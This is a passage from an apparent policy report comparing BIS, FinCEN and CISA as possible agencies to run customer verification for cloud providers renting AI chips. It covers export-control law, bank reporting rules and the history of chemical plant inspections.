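BIS has a stronger defence than this history suggests. The 2009 opinion interpreted regulations, which BIS can amend. It did not decide how far the statute could reach, and it predates ECRA. The new control also applies to chip shipments, not directly to the rental contract. Export officials have long blocked shipments of otherwise harmless items to buyers who would use them to build missiles. BIS could argue that refusing chips to a data centre that will rent them to a Chinese company is the same kind of decision. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS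 Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls.

This argument works well for new shipments. It also works fairly well when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, because the regulations count a change in end use or end user as an in-country transfer. Critics would answer that the data centre still has the chips and is only selling a service, as BIS said in 2009.

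The 90-day deadline is much harder to defend. Suppose a data centre in Thailand has been renting 2,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2024. It has received no new chips, and neither the user nor the use has changed, so it is unclear which transaction needs the licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the specific prohibition that such a licence would lift. BIS can probably refuse to let the data centre have any more chips, but its power to penalise the data centre for continuing the existing contract looks doubtful.

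#### BIS's claim that the 2023 control already applied

BIS also responds that much of this was already illegal. It asserts in the rule's introduction that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" was never limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS now reads "for" as including shipments on behalf of a Chinese company, such as when that company buys the chips or rents more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power.

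The two remaining tests can give different results. Take three data centres in Japan that each rent chips to a single Chinese company.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company rents | New control (over 12 million TPP) | 2023 control as BIS reads it (over 50 percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 500 | 300 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
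| 1,000 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

A data centre that checks only its total TPP could therefore miss a licence requirement for a small site with one dominant customer.

BIS may well be right that "for an entity" can include a main tenant. If a developer builds a data centre in Malaysia for a single Chinese company, it is natural to say the chips are for that company. But the 50 percent figure comes from BIS's 2026 explanation, not the text of the control. BIS's reading is also hard to reconcile with its support for new legislation and with the May 2025 policy statement. That statement treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons use, which would be strange if many of the shipments involved already needed a licence.

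The National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had always existed without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about older deployments "contestable". BIS has nonetheless advised companies that violated the 2023 control to report themselves. A data centre operator that took legal advice in 2024 and concluded that its rentals were lawful must now decide whether to report them. BIS would struggle to punish such a company, because courts expect the government to give fair notice of what it forbids before imposing a penalty.

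Companies may struggle to get any of these questions before a judge. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had clearly gone beyond its statute, or wait for a penalty and fight that. Many suppliers would rather not sue an agency that decides their licence applications. The rule could therefore last for years even if parts of it are legally weak, but those weaknesses would make it a poor basis for a larger scheme.

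### The dispute behind the rule

BIS attributed its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. BIS still issued the rule in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau.

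The announcement came two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get restricted chips, which it denies. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, and that "Commerce has the pen". The list names foreign companies that need a licence to receive specified American items.

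Other accounts of the dispute rely mostly on unnamed officials. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* relays an Axios report that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Kessler reportedly told other officials that the decision was the secretary's. Axios also described Bessent confronting Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, but Commerce denies that this conversation took place.

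According to UA.News, President Trump offered an explanation similar to Axios's, saying that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid an escalation with China. The White House has said that Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* cites a report that Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

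It isn't clear from this whether BIS staff opposed the remote access rule. They may have supported it and lost the argument inside Commerce, or thought it was badly drafted. Either way, the public wording weakens BIS's standing with the companies that must ask it what the rule means.

The Megaspeed dispute matters more for the choice of a lead agency. Under the rules, an interagency committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, and Bessent claimed that four bodies outside Commerce were in favour, but Commerce was still able to hold up the decision. If BIS led a customer verification scheme, it might receive an alarming report about a customer, agree with the intelligence agencies about what it meant, and still have to wait for the Commerce Secretary to decide whether acting would upset trade talks. Moving the scheme to another department would take the decision away from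 one responsible for promoting exports, though trade politics would remain a factor.

### BIS as an enforcer

Under ECRA, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in American exports, which may deter a cloud provider more than a fine.

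BIS has used these powers against large American companies. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which it had kept supplying after its two main competitors stopped. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university. Both companies had lawyers, compliance departments and strong commercial reasons to resist, so BIS does better on enforcement culture than an agency that relies on voluntary cooperation.

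Those cases involved American sellers and goods that left shipping records. A foreign company that rents out chips is harder to investigate. BIS began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to the Associated Press. Megaspeed claims that inspections involving BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found nothing illegal, but none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Singapore's police are also investigating the company, although they have said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. BIS needs help from foreign governments to inspect data centres abroad, and some of those governments want the data centres' business.

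BIS could investigate an American cloud provider much more easily than a foreign one, because its agents could serve a subpoena in Virginia and interview the staff without going through a foreign ministry. BIS investigators are therefore better placed to enforce the domestic scheme, which the agency has no clear power to run, than the foreign scheme it already has.

#### Letters to individual companies

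BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a new general rule. It does this by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which covers particular items, customers or destinations. In August 2022 it used one to stop Nvidia from selling A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, weeks before it published general restrictions. BIS can also send these letters to companies that aren't chipmakers, as it did in 2026 to Anthropic, an American AI developer. The remote access rule also gives BIS the power to send such letters about data centres.

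A letter is useful when BIS learns about one dangerous customer and wants a supplier to stop the next delivery. It would be a poor way to run a verification scheme, because the recipient's competitors may not know the restriction exists. The customer can go to one of them, and other providers can't learn from the letter what BIS considers suspicious. Each letter also has to rest on BIS's power over exports, so BIS can't use one to demand the names of American customers who rent chips in the United States.

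#### Promoting exports and controlling them

BIS says its goals include an effective export control system and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". These goals can conflict because selling more chips can help American companies stay ahead but also help their Chinese rivals catch up.

Recent decisions have alternated between easing and tightening controls. In July 2025 Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration was easing off technology controls as it sought leverage in trade talks. That September BIS published an "affiliates rule" extending its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms on its lists. The rule required suppliers to find out who owned their customers, much as a cloud verification scheme would. BIS then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security,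 2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) links the suspension to trade negotiations with China.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider, case by case, licences to sell China chips in the H200's class, and required customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Yet Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes Bessent as saying in November that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get nothing better than Nvidia's A100, a much weaker chip than the H200. Two cabinet departments apparently disagreed about what the president's policy was.

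Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* relays a CNN report in November 2026 that Commerce had also not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year. A lack of suspicious companies is unlikely to explain such a long pause. Elected officials are entitled to trade security for other goals, but cloud providers will put less effort into checking ownership if they expect the government to suspend the requirement before the next summit.

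#### Staff and budget

BIS is also small for the work it does. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025, less than a twentieth of what Megaspeed alone reportedly spent on Nvidia chips. It has had fewer than 600 staff, who also handle aircraft parts, chemicals, machine tools and thousands of other products. The remote access rule adds licence applications from data centres. BIS must judge each one individually, which could mean checking who owns dozens of customers. A domestic verification scheme would add work on American cloud providers, and BIS would need engineers who understand computing workloads as well as more licensing officers and agents.

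## FinCEN and the bank reporting system as a model for cloud providers

American banks have reported on their customers to the government for about half a century under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the act, receives reports from about 335,000 banks, casinos, money transmitters and other businesses, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Commerce borrowed several parts of this system for its 2024 cloud rule, including the identification programme and the "special measures" against foreign customers. It would be natural to ask FinCEN to run a cloud version too, but whether that would work depends on how much of the system is still useful when companies are monitoring computing power instead of money.

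### What a bank has to do

A bank must first collect at least a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. It must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of it, and one person who controls it, such as the chief executive.

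The bank then monitors the account. It must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves the proceeds of crime, lacks an apparent lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime. It has 30 days to file after first detecting grounds for a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a September 2026 statement by FinCEN and the bank regulators that the secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence. A bank may still ask a customer where money came from or what a payment is for.

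Banks must also file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added two ways to share information. Under section 314(a), investigators who reasonably suspect someone of money laundering or terrorism can have FinCEN send that person's name to financial institutions, which have two weeks to search their records. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent out requests about 6,883 people and companies and got back 64,259 matches. Section 314(b) lets institutions that register with FinCEN share their suspicions with each other and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Registration is voluntary, and about 7,200 institutions have registered.

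### Who inspects the banks

FinCEN writes the rules, keeps the reports and can penalise anyone who breaks the Bank Secrecy Act, but other agencies do most of the inspections. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examine banks, and the National Credit Union Administration examines credit unions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines money transmitters and other businesses that have no financial regulator of their own.

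FinCEN can therefore manage with a small staff. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) puts FinCEN's 2024 budget at $229 million, with money for 350 staff. These figures come from the president's budget request to Congress, not the final budget.

No federal agency examines cloud providers the way bank regulators examine banks. If cloud providers were legally classified as "financial institutions," the IRS would inspect them under FinCEN's existing rules, and tax examiners would have to judge whether a company such as Amazon had properly checked who owns a customer. FinCEN could give the job to another agency, but that agency would need to hire people who understand cloud computing.

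Dividing the work this way also slows changes to the rules. When FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes in April 2026, three of the bank regulators issued matching proposals at the same time, but the Federal Reserve published its own version in July.

### One suspicious payment

Suppose an Ohio company that sells restaurant equipment receives $3 million from a trading company in Dubai that has no website. Until the day before, the payment was supposed to come from a bank in Shanghai. Two days after receiving the money, the Ohio company sends most of it to a dealer in AI servers.

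The bank's software flags the transfer because it is much larger than anything the company has received before. An analyst calls to ask who will use the servers, and the company won't say. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) lists all of this among its warning signs for export-control evasion: a purchase that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a late change of payment route away from a country of concern, a company with almost no web presence, and a customer who refuses to name the end user.

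The analyst files a SAR with the code "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", which marks it as a possible export case. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years. The Ohio company doesn't know about the report and may keep its account.

The report then goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. An export investigator searching for the code finds it, perhaps along with another bank's report on the same trading company in Dubai. The investigator asks the bank for the invoices behind its report, which the bank must hand over. If there are signs of money laundering, the investigator can also use section 314(a) to find out where else the Ohio company has accounts. The case may lead to an indictment or a seized shipment, or nothing may come of it.

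### A chip rental split between three providers

Suppose Congress has put cloud providers under the same rules as banks, and the Delaware company splits its order for 1,000 H100s evenly among three of them.

A reporting system that relies on suspicion would miss a registered company that uses three cloud providers and pays its bills. None of the providers would have reason to suspect a crime, so none would file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and FinCEN would have no reports to match.

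The currency transaction report (CTR) is a much better model for this problem. If every provider had to report any rental of more than 250 H100s, whether or not it looked suspicious, FinCEN could add up the reports on a company that rented from three providers. But this would only work if the reporting threshold were well below the number of chips the government cares about.

The customer could respond by signing up through three different Delaware companies. FinCEN could then connect the reports only if they named the companies' owners and the owners had told the truth. FinCEN had expected to be able to check ownership independently, because the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most American companies to tell it who owned them. But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster. Some foreign companies that register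 to do business in a state must still report their foreign owners, but a Delaware company with a parent in Singapore doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it.

Splitting an order between cloud providers can make the computing power less useful to the customer. Egan and Heim point out that AI developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster, because the chips must exchange data quickly during training. A large training run divided between three rival clouds may barely work, whereas dividing $30,000 in cash between four banks takes only an afternoon. This difficulty is less of a deterrent to a customer who wants to run many small experiments or serve a finished model to users, since those jobs don't need to share a cluster.

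Congress made it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). A cloud scheme would need a similar offence, because splitting an order between suppliers is otherwise legal and often sensible.

Providers could also share information with each other, as banks do under section 314(b). Banks don't seem to rely on this much. About 65,000 SARs, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. Sharing might work better in cloud computing, where a handful of companies hold most of the market. The companies would worry about antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what companies may share. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

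### What banks know and cloud providers don't

Banks know the signs of many crimes. Mondaq's *Following The Money* describes a FinCEN analysis of 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling. In 57 percent of the money transmitters' reports, the sender and recipient had no verifiable family connection, and in 13 percent the money followed known migration routes. A bank can program its software to look for these signs.

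Cloud providers have no such list for dangerous AI work. Usage data may suggest that a customer is training a model, though Egan and Heim warn that running a finished model can also take a lot of computing power. The data won't show what the model is for, since a company training a system to find fraud and one training a system to break into networks could receive very similar bills.

Hacking is different because providers have years of experience with its signs, such as stolen payment cards and servers that suddenly start scanning other people's networks. But they need to act within minutes, so a report to the Treasury 30 days later would do little good.

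The deadline is also too long for large training runs. A big enough cluster can finish one in less than a month, so a provider could meet the deadline and still report the run after it had ended.

Investigators can sometimes recover stolen money, but no one can freeze a trained model after the customer has downloaded it. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, and the program's partners froze about half of it.

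Cloud providers would probably also report far too much. Banks file a SAR whenever they are in doubt, because an unnecessary report takes only the time to write it, while missing a serious case may lead to a large fine. Providers would be in doubt much more often than banks, at least for the first few years.

### Could FinCEN regulate cloud providers without Congress?

Treasury would have a hard time bringing cloud providers under the Bank Secrecy Act without a new law. The act applies mainly to "financial institutions", which 31 U.S.C. 5312 defines with a long list of businesses. The list includes banks, credit unions, securities brokers, currency exchanges, credit card systems, insurance companies, casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies, car dealers and telegraph companies, but not cloud providers.

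The list ends with two catch-all clauses. One covers any business whose activity the Treasury Secretary determines by regulation to be "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" an activity in which a listed business is "authorized to engage". The other lets the Secretary designate businesses whose "cash transactions have a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory matters". The second clause does not help with cloud providers, because almost no one pays cash to rent AI chips.

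The similarity clause is more promising than it looks because it refers to anything a listed business is allowed to do, and federal rules let national banks sell spare computing capacity that they bought for their own use. Treasury could argue that cloud providers do the same thing on a larger scale. It could also argue that cloud providers resemble telegraph companies, because both carry other people's data.

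These arguments fit the words of the statute but not its purpose. Telegraph companies are on the list because they used to send money, and a bank that sells spare computing capacity isn't doing the kind of business that worried Congress. If banks' side activities were enough, Treasury could regulate many industries unrelated to finance. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. This statute leaves the decision to the Secretary, which would help Treasury, but a judge would still ask whether the decision was reasonable. Treasury would spend years in court and probably lose.

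FinCEN has used the clause for businesses much closer to banking than cloud providers are. In 2024 it added certain investment advisers, who manage other people's money, to the definition. They were due to comply in January 2026, but FinCEN postponed this to January 2028 and may still revise the rule (Bolter 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*). Adding cloud providers would be a less obvious extension and is unlikely to go any faster.

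FinCEN also has a narrower power to order ordinary businesses in a particular area to report certain payments for up to 180 days at a time. In theory it could order data centre companies in Northern Virginia to report large payments for AI chips, but the order would have to serve the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, and it would be an odd basis for a permanent scheme.

Even if a rule survived in court, providers would have little to report about the customers who matter for export control or frontier AI. The Bank Secrecy Act lets Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions that are relevant to a possible violation of law. An American developer that trains a very large model isn't breaking any law, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia usually isn't either. The reports would mostly cover hacking, fraud and sanctions evasion.

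### How well the system works

Investigators use FinCEN's data heavily, running 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. The IRS's criminal investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against the data, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened had started from a report. The reports seem to be much more useful for filling in the background of known suspects than for finding new ones, which is what a cloud scheme would mostly need to do.

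The FBI linked 47.6 percent of its active organised-crime drug investigations to SARs or CTRs, but only 15.1 percent of its international terrorism investigations. This makes sense because drug trafficking produces a lot of cash and terrorism often costs very little. Across the five FBI programmes for which FinCEN gives figures, about 20,000 SARs named the people under investigation. Other agencies also use the reports, and some reports only become useful years later, but 20,000 is only about 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million that arrive in a year.

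About 1,400 users of the database answered a FinCEN survey, and around nine in ten said the database had given them new leads or information. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make these results less useful. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Justice Department needed a more rigorous method for its statistics on how investigators use the reports. The GAO also found that financial institutions wanted more feedback on whether their reports were useful.

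Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, nearly 180 times the budget they give for FinCEN. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it includes work that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require. It may be too high, but private companies clearly do most of the work and pay most of the cost.

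Banks didn't take the Bank Secrecy Act seriously until the government enforced it. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

FinCEN now imposes much larger penalties, though not many. It issued three in fiscal year 2025, totaling more than $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second action against the company. FinCEN does well on enforcement culture because it is willing to punish large companies with good lawyers, but its record depends on examiners at other agencies, who find many of the problems.

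### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Treasury is now trying to reduce checking and reporting. FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*.

The largest reform is the compliance programme rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* explains that the rule would let banks spend less effort on low-risk customers and would stop examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Bank regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN about significant supervisory actions. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* notes that the proposal doesn't change the rules for SARs or for sharing under section 314. In October, Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that people were still debating whether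 the proposal would make supervision smarter or weaker.

On 17 November FinCEN also proposed making permanent an existing exemption under which banks need not identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account (*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, Newsroom America, 2026). But the rule would specify what banks must collect about each owner and confirm that they may ask for more. The same month FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on many more cross-border payments (*FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, Law360).

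Letting banks concentrate on their riskiest customers is reasonable because they have had decades to learn who those customers are. Cloud providers lack that experience and would need more specific instructions from the government. FinCEN would also be taking on an unfamiliar industry while the Treasury was telling it to require less of the industries it already regulates.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

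Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, modeled their cloud scheme on the bank system but proposed that a new unit in the Commerce Department run it instead of FinCEN. The unit would draw on expertise from BIS, NIST, FinCEN and the industry, and would work with the Defense and State Departments.

They argued that the government has more control over rented chips than over exported ones, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but an exported chip can't be taken back. For that reason they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and wanted to find out who was using large amounts of computing power before deciding what to restrict.

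The proposed scheme would begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, a threshold that would have affected only a handful of models in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out each customer's total without looking at its data. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. Those checks would cover the customer's directors, owners and stated purpose, and anyone it re-rented the chips to.

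Providers would report customers who matched "high-risk" profiles written by the government. A profile might include strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funds or a request for far more computing power than leading models need. This is a sensible departure from the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that banks file, because providers wouldn't have to recognise crimes that nobody has described yet.

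The threshold is less suited to export control. The Delaware company's 1,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^24 operations in three months at their theoretical maximum. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25, so the company would use less than 40 percent of the threshold. It wouldn't set off the first warning, so it wouldn't need to split its order. Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss smaller models, including some that could help with biological weapons, and suggested other safeguards for those.

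Some of Egan and Heim's assumptions have since failed. They hoped FinCEN's ownership register would make shell companies easier to detect, but FinCEN has since exempted almost every company the register would have covered. They also thought Commerce could start under President Trump's 2021 executive order. Commerce tried to do so three months after their paper came out, but its rule covered only foreign customers and was never finished. Egan and Heim had recognised that the president might need to issue a new order, particularly to cover developers that train on their own chips.

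### The joint alerts with BIS

FinCEN already helps enforce export controls on chips. It published joint alerts with BIS in June 2022 and May 2023 about Russian attempts to evade the controls, and a notice in November 2023 that covered the rest of the world. The law firm Crowell counted 22 warning signs in the first alert. In the November notice, FinCEN told banks to look closely at trade in AI chips and graphics processors.

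Each set of warnings came with a code for banks to put in their SARs. BIS needed a way to sort the reports because it had only about 150 enforcement agents for the whole country, according to remarks by Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, published in the trade newsletter WTTL.

The early results were good. FinCEN found almost $1 billion in suspicious activity in reports that banks filed after the Russia alerts. Axelrod said in May 2023 that BIS had found one in three of the reports with the Russia code directly useful and had acted on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). He didn't say how many reports there were, and he had an interest in praising the programme, but one in three is a high rate for a database that receives millions of reports.

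The work may no longer be a priority. FinCEN listed twelve alerts, notices and analyses for fiscal year 2025, and none appears to be a joint publication with BIS. The closest is an advisory on Iran that covers weapons procurement. Most of the others are about cartels, terrorism or fraud.

The alerts work for chip sales because a sale produces an invoice, a shipping document and a payment that a bank can compare. A bank can learn much less from a cloud bill, since a payment to Microsoft could be to rent 1,000 AI chips or to use office software.

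But if the Delaware company pays all three providers from the same account, its bank can see the payments to all of them, which no cloud provider can, along with any money that arrives from Singapore or Shenzhen. FinCEN and BIS could publish another notice asking banks to look for small companies that receive money from China and quickly pay it to several cloud providers. This wouldn't need a new law, because banks must already report suspected evasion of export controls. The notice would be most useful for data centres abroad, since for chips in Virginia the bank would often have no violation to suspect.

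## CISA's record as a partner and as a regulator

Unlike BIS and FinCEN, CISA usually can't punish the companies that report to it, because Congress created it mainly to help companies defend themselves. But until 2023 it also inspected chemical plants, and could fine them or shut them down. That programme is the best available evidence of how CISA would treat cloud providers if it had to regulate them.

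The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 made CISA responsible for coordinating a national effort to protect critical infrastructure. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would weaken national security, the economy, or public health and safety. CISA scans companies' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, publishes alerts about flaws that hackers are using, runs exercises, and gives briefings, some of them classified. Since 2021, its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has brought companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft together with government analysts to plan against hacking campaigns. All of this is voluntary for companies. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their networks, but it has no general power to order businesses to do so.

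CISA's closest thing to a customer verification power is the subpoena power Congress gave it in January 2021. If CISA finds a vulnerable system online, thinks it belongs to critical infrastructure and can't tell who runs it, it can make an internet provider identify the customer so that CISA can warn a potential victim. CISA can't use this power to find out who is behind an attack, or to make a provider collect information it doesn't already have.

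### Sharing without fear of a fine

A company that has just been hacked has good reasons to keep quiet, since its customers may sue and anything it tells a regulator could become evidence against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is older than the agency but has the same initials, reduces these risks. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, and it stops the government from using what they share to regulate their lawful activities. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and keeps business information confidential.

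The act would be little help with customer verification. It would protect a provider that told CISA someone was attacking banks from one of its servers. But a chart showing that a group in Shenzhen owns a Delaware company isn't a sign of an attack, so the act wouldn't protect a provider that shared it.

The act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend the act to 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal over free speech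 concerns.

These lapses roughly tested whether companies share threat data because the law protects them. Thirty-five business associations say that fast sharing depends on the act's legal certainty. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have only a limited effect on sharing. The lapse may have been too short to change habits, or companies may have guessed that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, as it did in February 2026.

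### Inspecting chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme in 2007 to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals, and CISA inherited it in 2018. A site that acquired more than a set amount of a listed chemical had 60 days to fill in an online survey, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2023). CISA used the answers to screen more than 40,000 sites and rated about 3,200 as high-risk. Only the high-risk sites had to write a security plan, meet 18 standards and accept inspections.

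A cloud scheme could filter customers in the same way, and would have the same problems with self-reported data. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019) recounts that officials compared their list of sites with those of other agencies and the states, and found about 1,000 sites that should have filed a survey but hadn't. GAO also estimated that more than 2,700 sites had miscalculated how far a toxic cloud could spread. Homeland Security then began collecting the underlying data and doing the calculation itself. A cloud regulator could similarly ask providers for chip types and hours, calculate the computing power itself, and compare providers' reports with chip sales.

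#### Checking names against the terrorist watchlist

Chemical companies can't see the government's terrorist watchlist, so from 2015 CISA checked their employees and some visitors against it. A site could send CISA names and dates of birth, or rely on a credential from another federal vetting programme. CISA kept checking people after approving them, which matters because someone can be added to the list after they are hired.

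The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. GAO puts its cost at about $500,000 a year for eight years, which comes to roughly $300,000 per match. The per-match figure excludes the sites' own costs, but it also doesn't count any terrorists who were deterred from applying.

CISA therefore has experience of checking private companies' lists against government records on a small budget. Cloud customers would be harder to check, because matching a name and birth date to a list is much simpler than working out who controls a holding company in Singapore. A match also did not guarantee that the facility would be warned, since Homeland Security's policy was to contact facilities where appropriate, taking account of the needs of law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

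#### Fines that CISA hardly used

CISA normally ordered a site that broke the rules to fix the problem by a deadline. The statute, as printed in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), allowed deadlines of up to 180 days. If the site missed the deadline, CISA could fine it, order it to stop operating, or both. CISA could skip the first order if a site lied or failed to file its survey. Fines ranged from $1,000 a day for a minor failing to $10,000 a day for a major one, and sites could appeal.

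In practice, officials preferred persuasion to penalties. By April 2015 they had inspected 83 sites for compliance and found that nearly half weren't fully following their own security plans. They had not fined anyone because they thought working with the sites was more productive. Anderson reports that by May 2018 they had carried out 3,553 inspections and ordered corrective action at two sites. Penalties in other cases since fiscal year 2015 came to $38,691.88.

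CISA issued few penalties even though its inspectors often found problems. Murray (2023), CISA's chemical security chief, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. They added the gaps to the site's plan for repair. Relying on repairs rather than penalties may well have been sensible, because chemical companies want to keep terrorists out of their plants and will usually fix a security gap once someone points it out.

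A cloud provider's interests are different, because it loses money when it turns a customer away. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting out 1,000 H100s for 90 days would bring in about $4.3 million. At CISA's top penalty rate for one major failing at a chemical plant, the fine over the same period would be $900,000, and the provider might reasonably expect never to pay it.

The programme also started slowly, and compliance inspections began six years after it was founded. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials needed another seven to nine years to review the security plans they had already received, although they cleared the backlog by the end of 2016. GAO also found that officials used no threat data when rating 90 percent of the high-risk sites, and five-year-old data for the rest. They later fixed this too, but a cloud scheme would need current intelligence about its customers sooner.

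#### What stopped in July 2023

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Paul blocked the bill in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes him arguing that the programme burdened businesses and kept new ones out of the industry. He also said it duplicated other agencies' work. GAO had found some duplication with six of the eight other federal programmes it reviewed, along with some gaps between them.

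CISA could no longer make sites report their chemicals, follow their security plans or let inspectors in, and it closed the portal for checking names. Murray estimated that within four months at least 200 new sites had acquired chemicals that warranted better security. CISA no longer knows where all the dangerous chemicals are, and GAO judged the programme's remaining data too unreliable to use.

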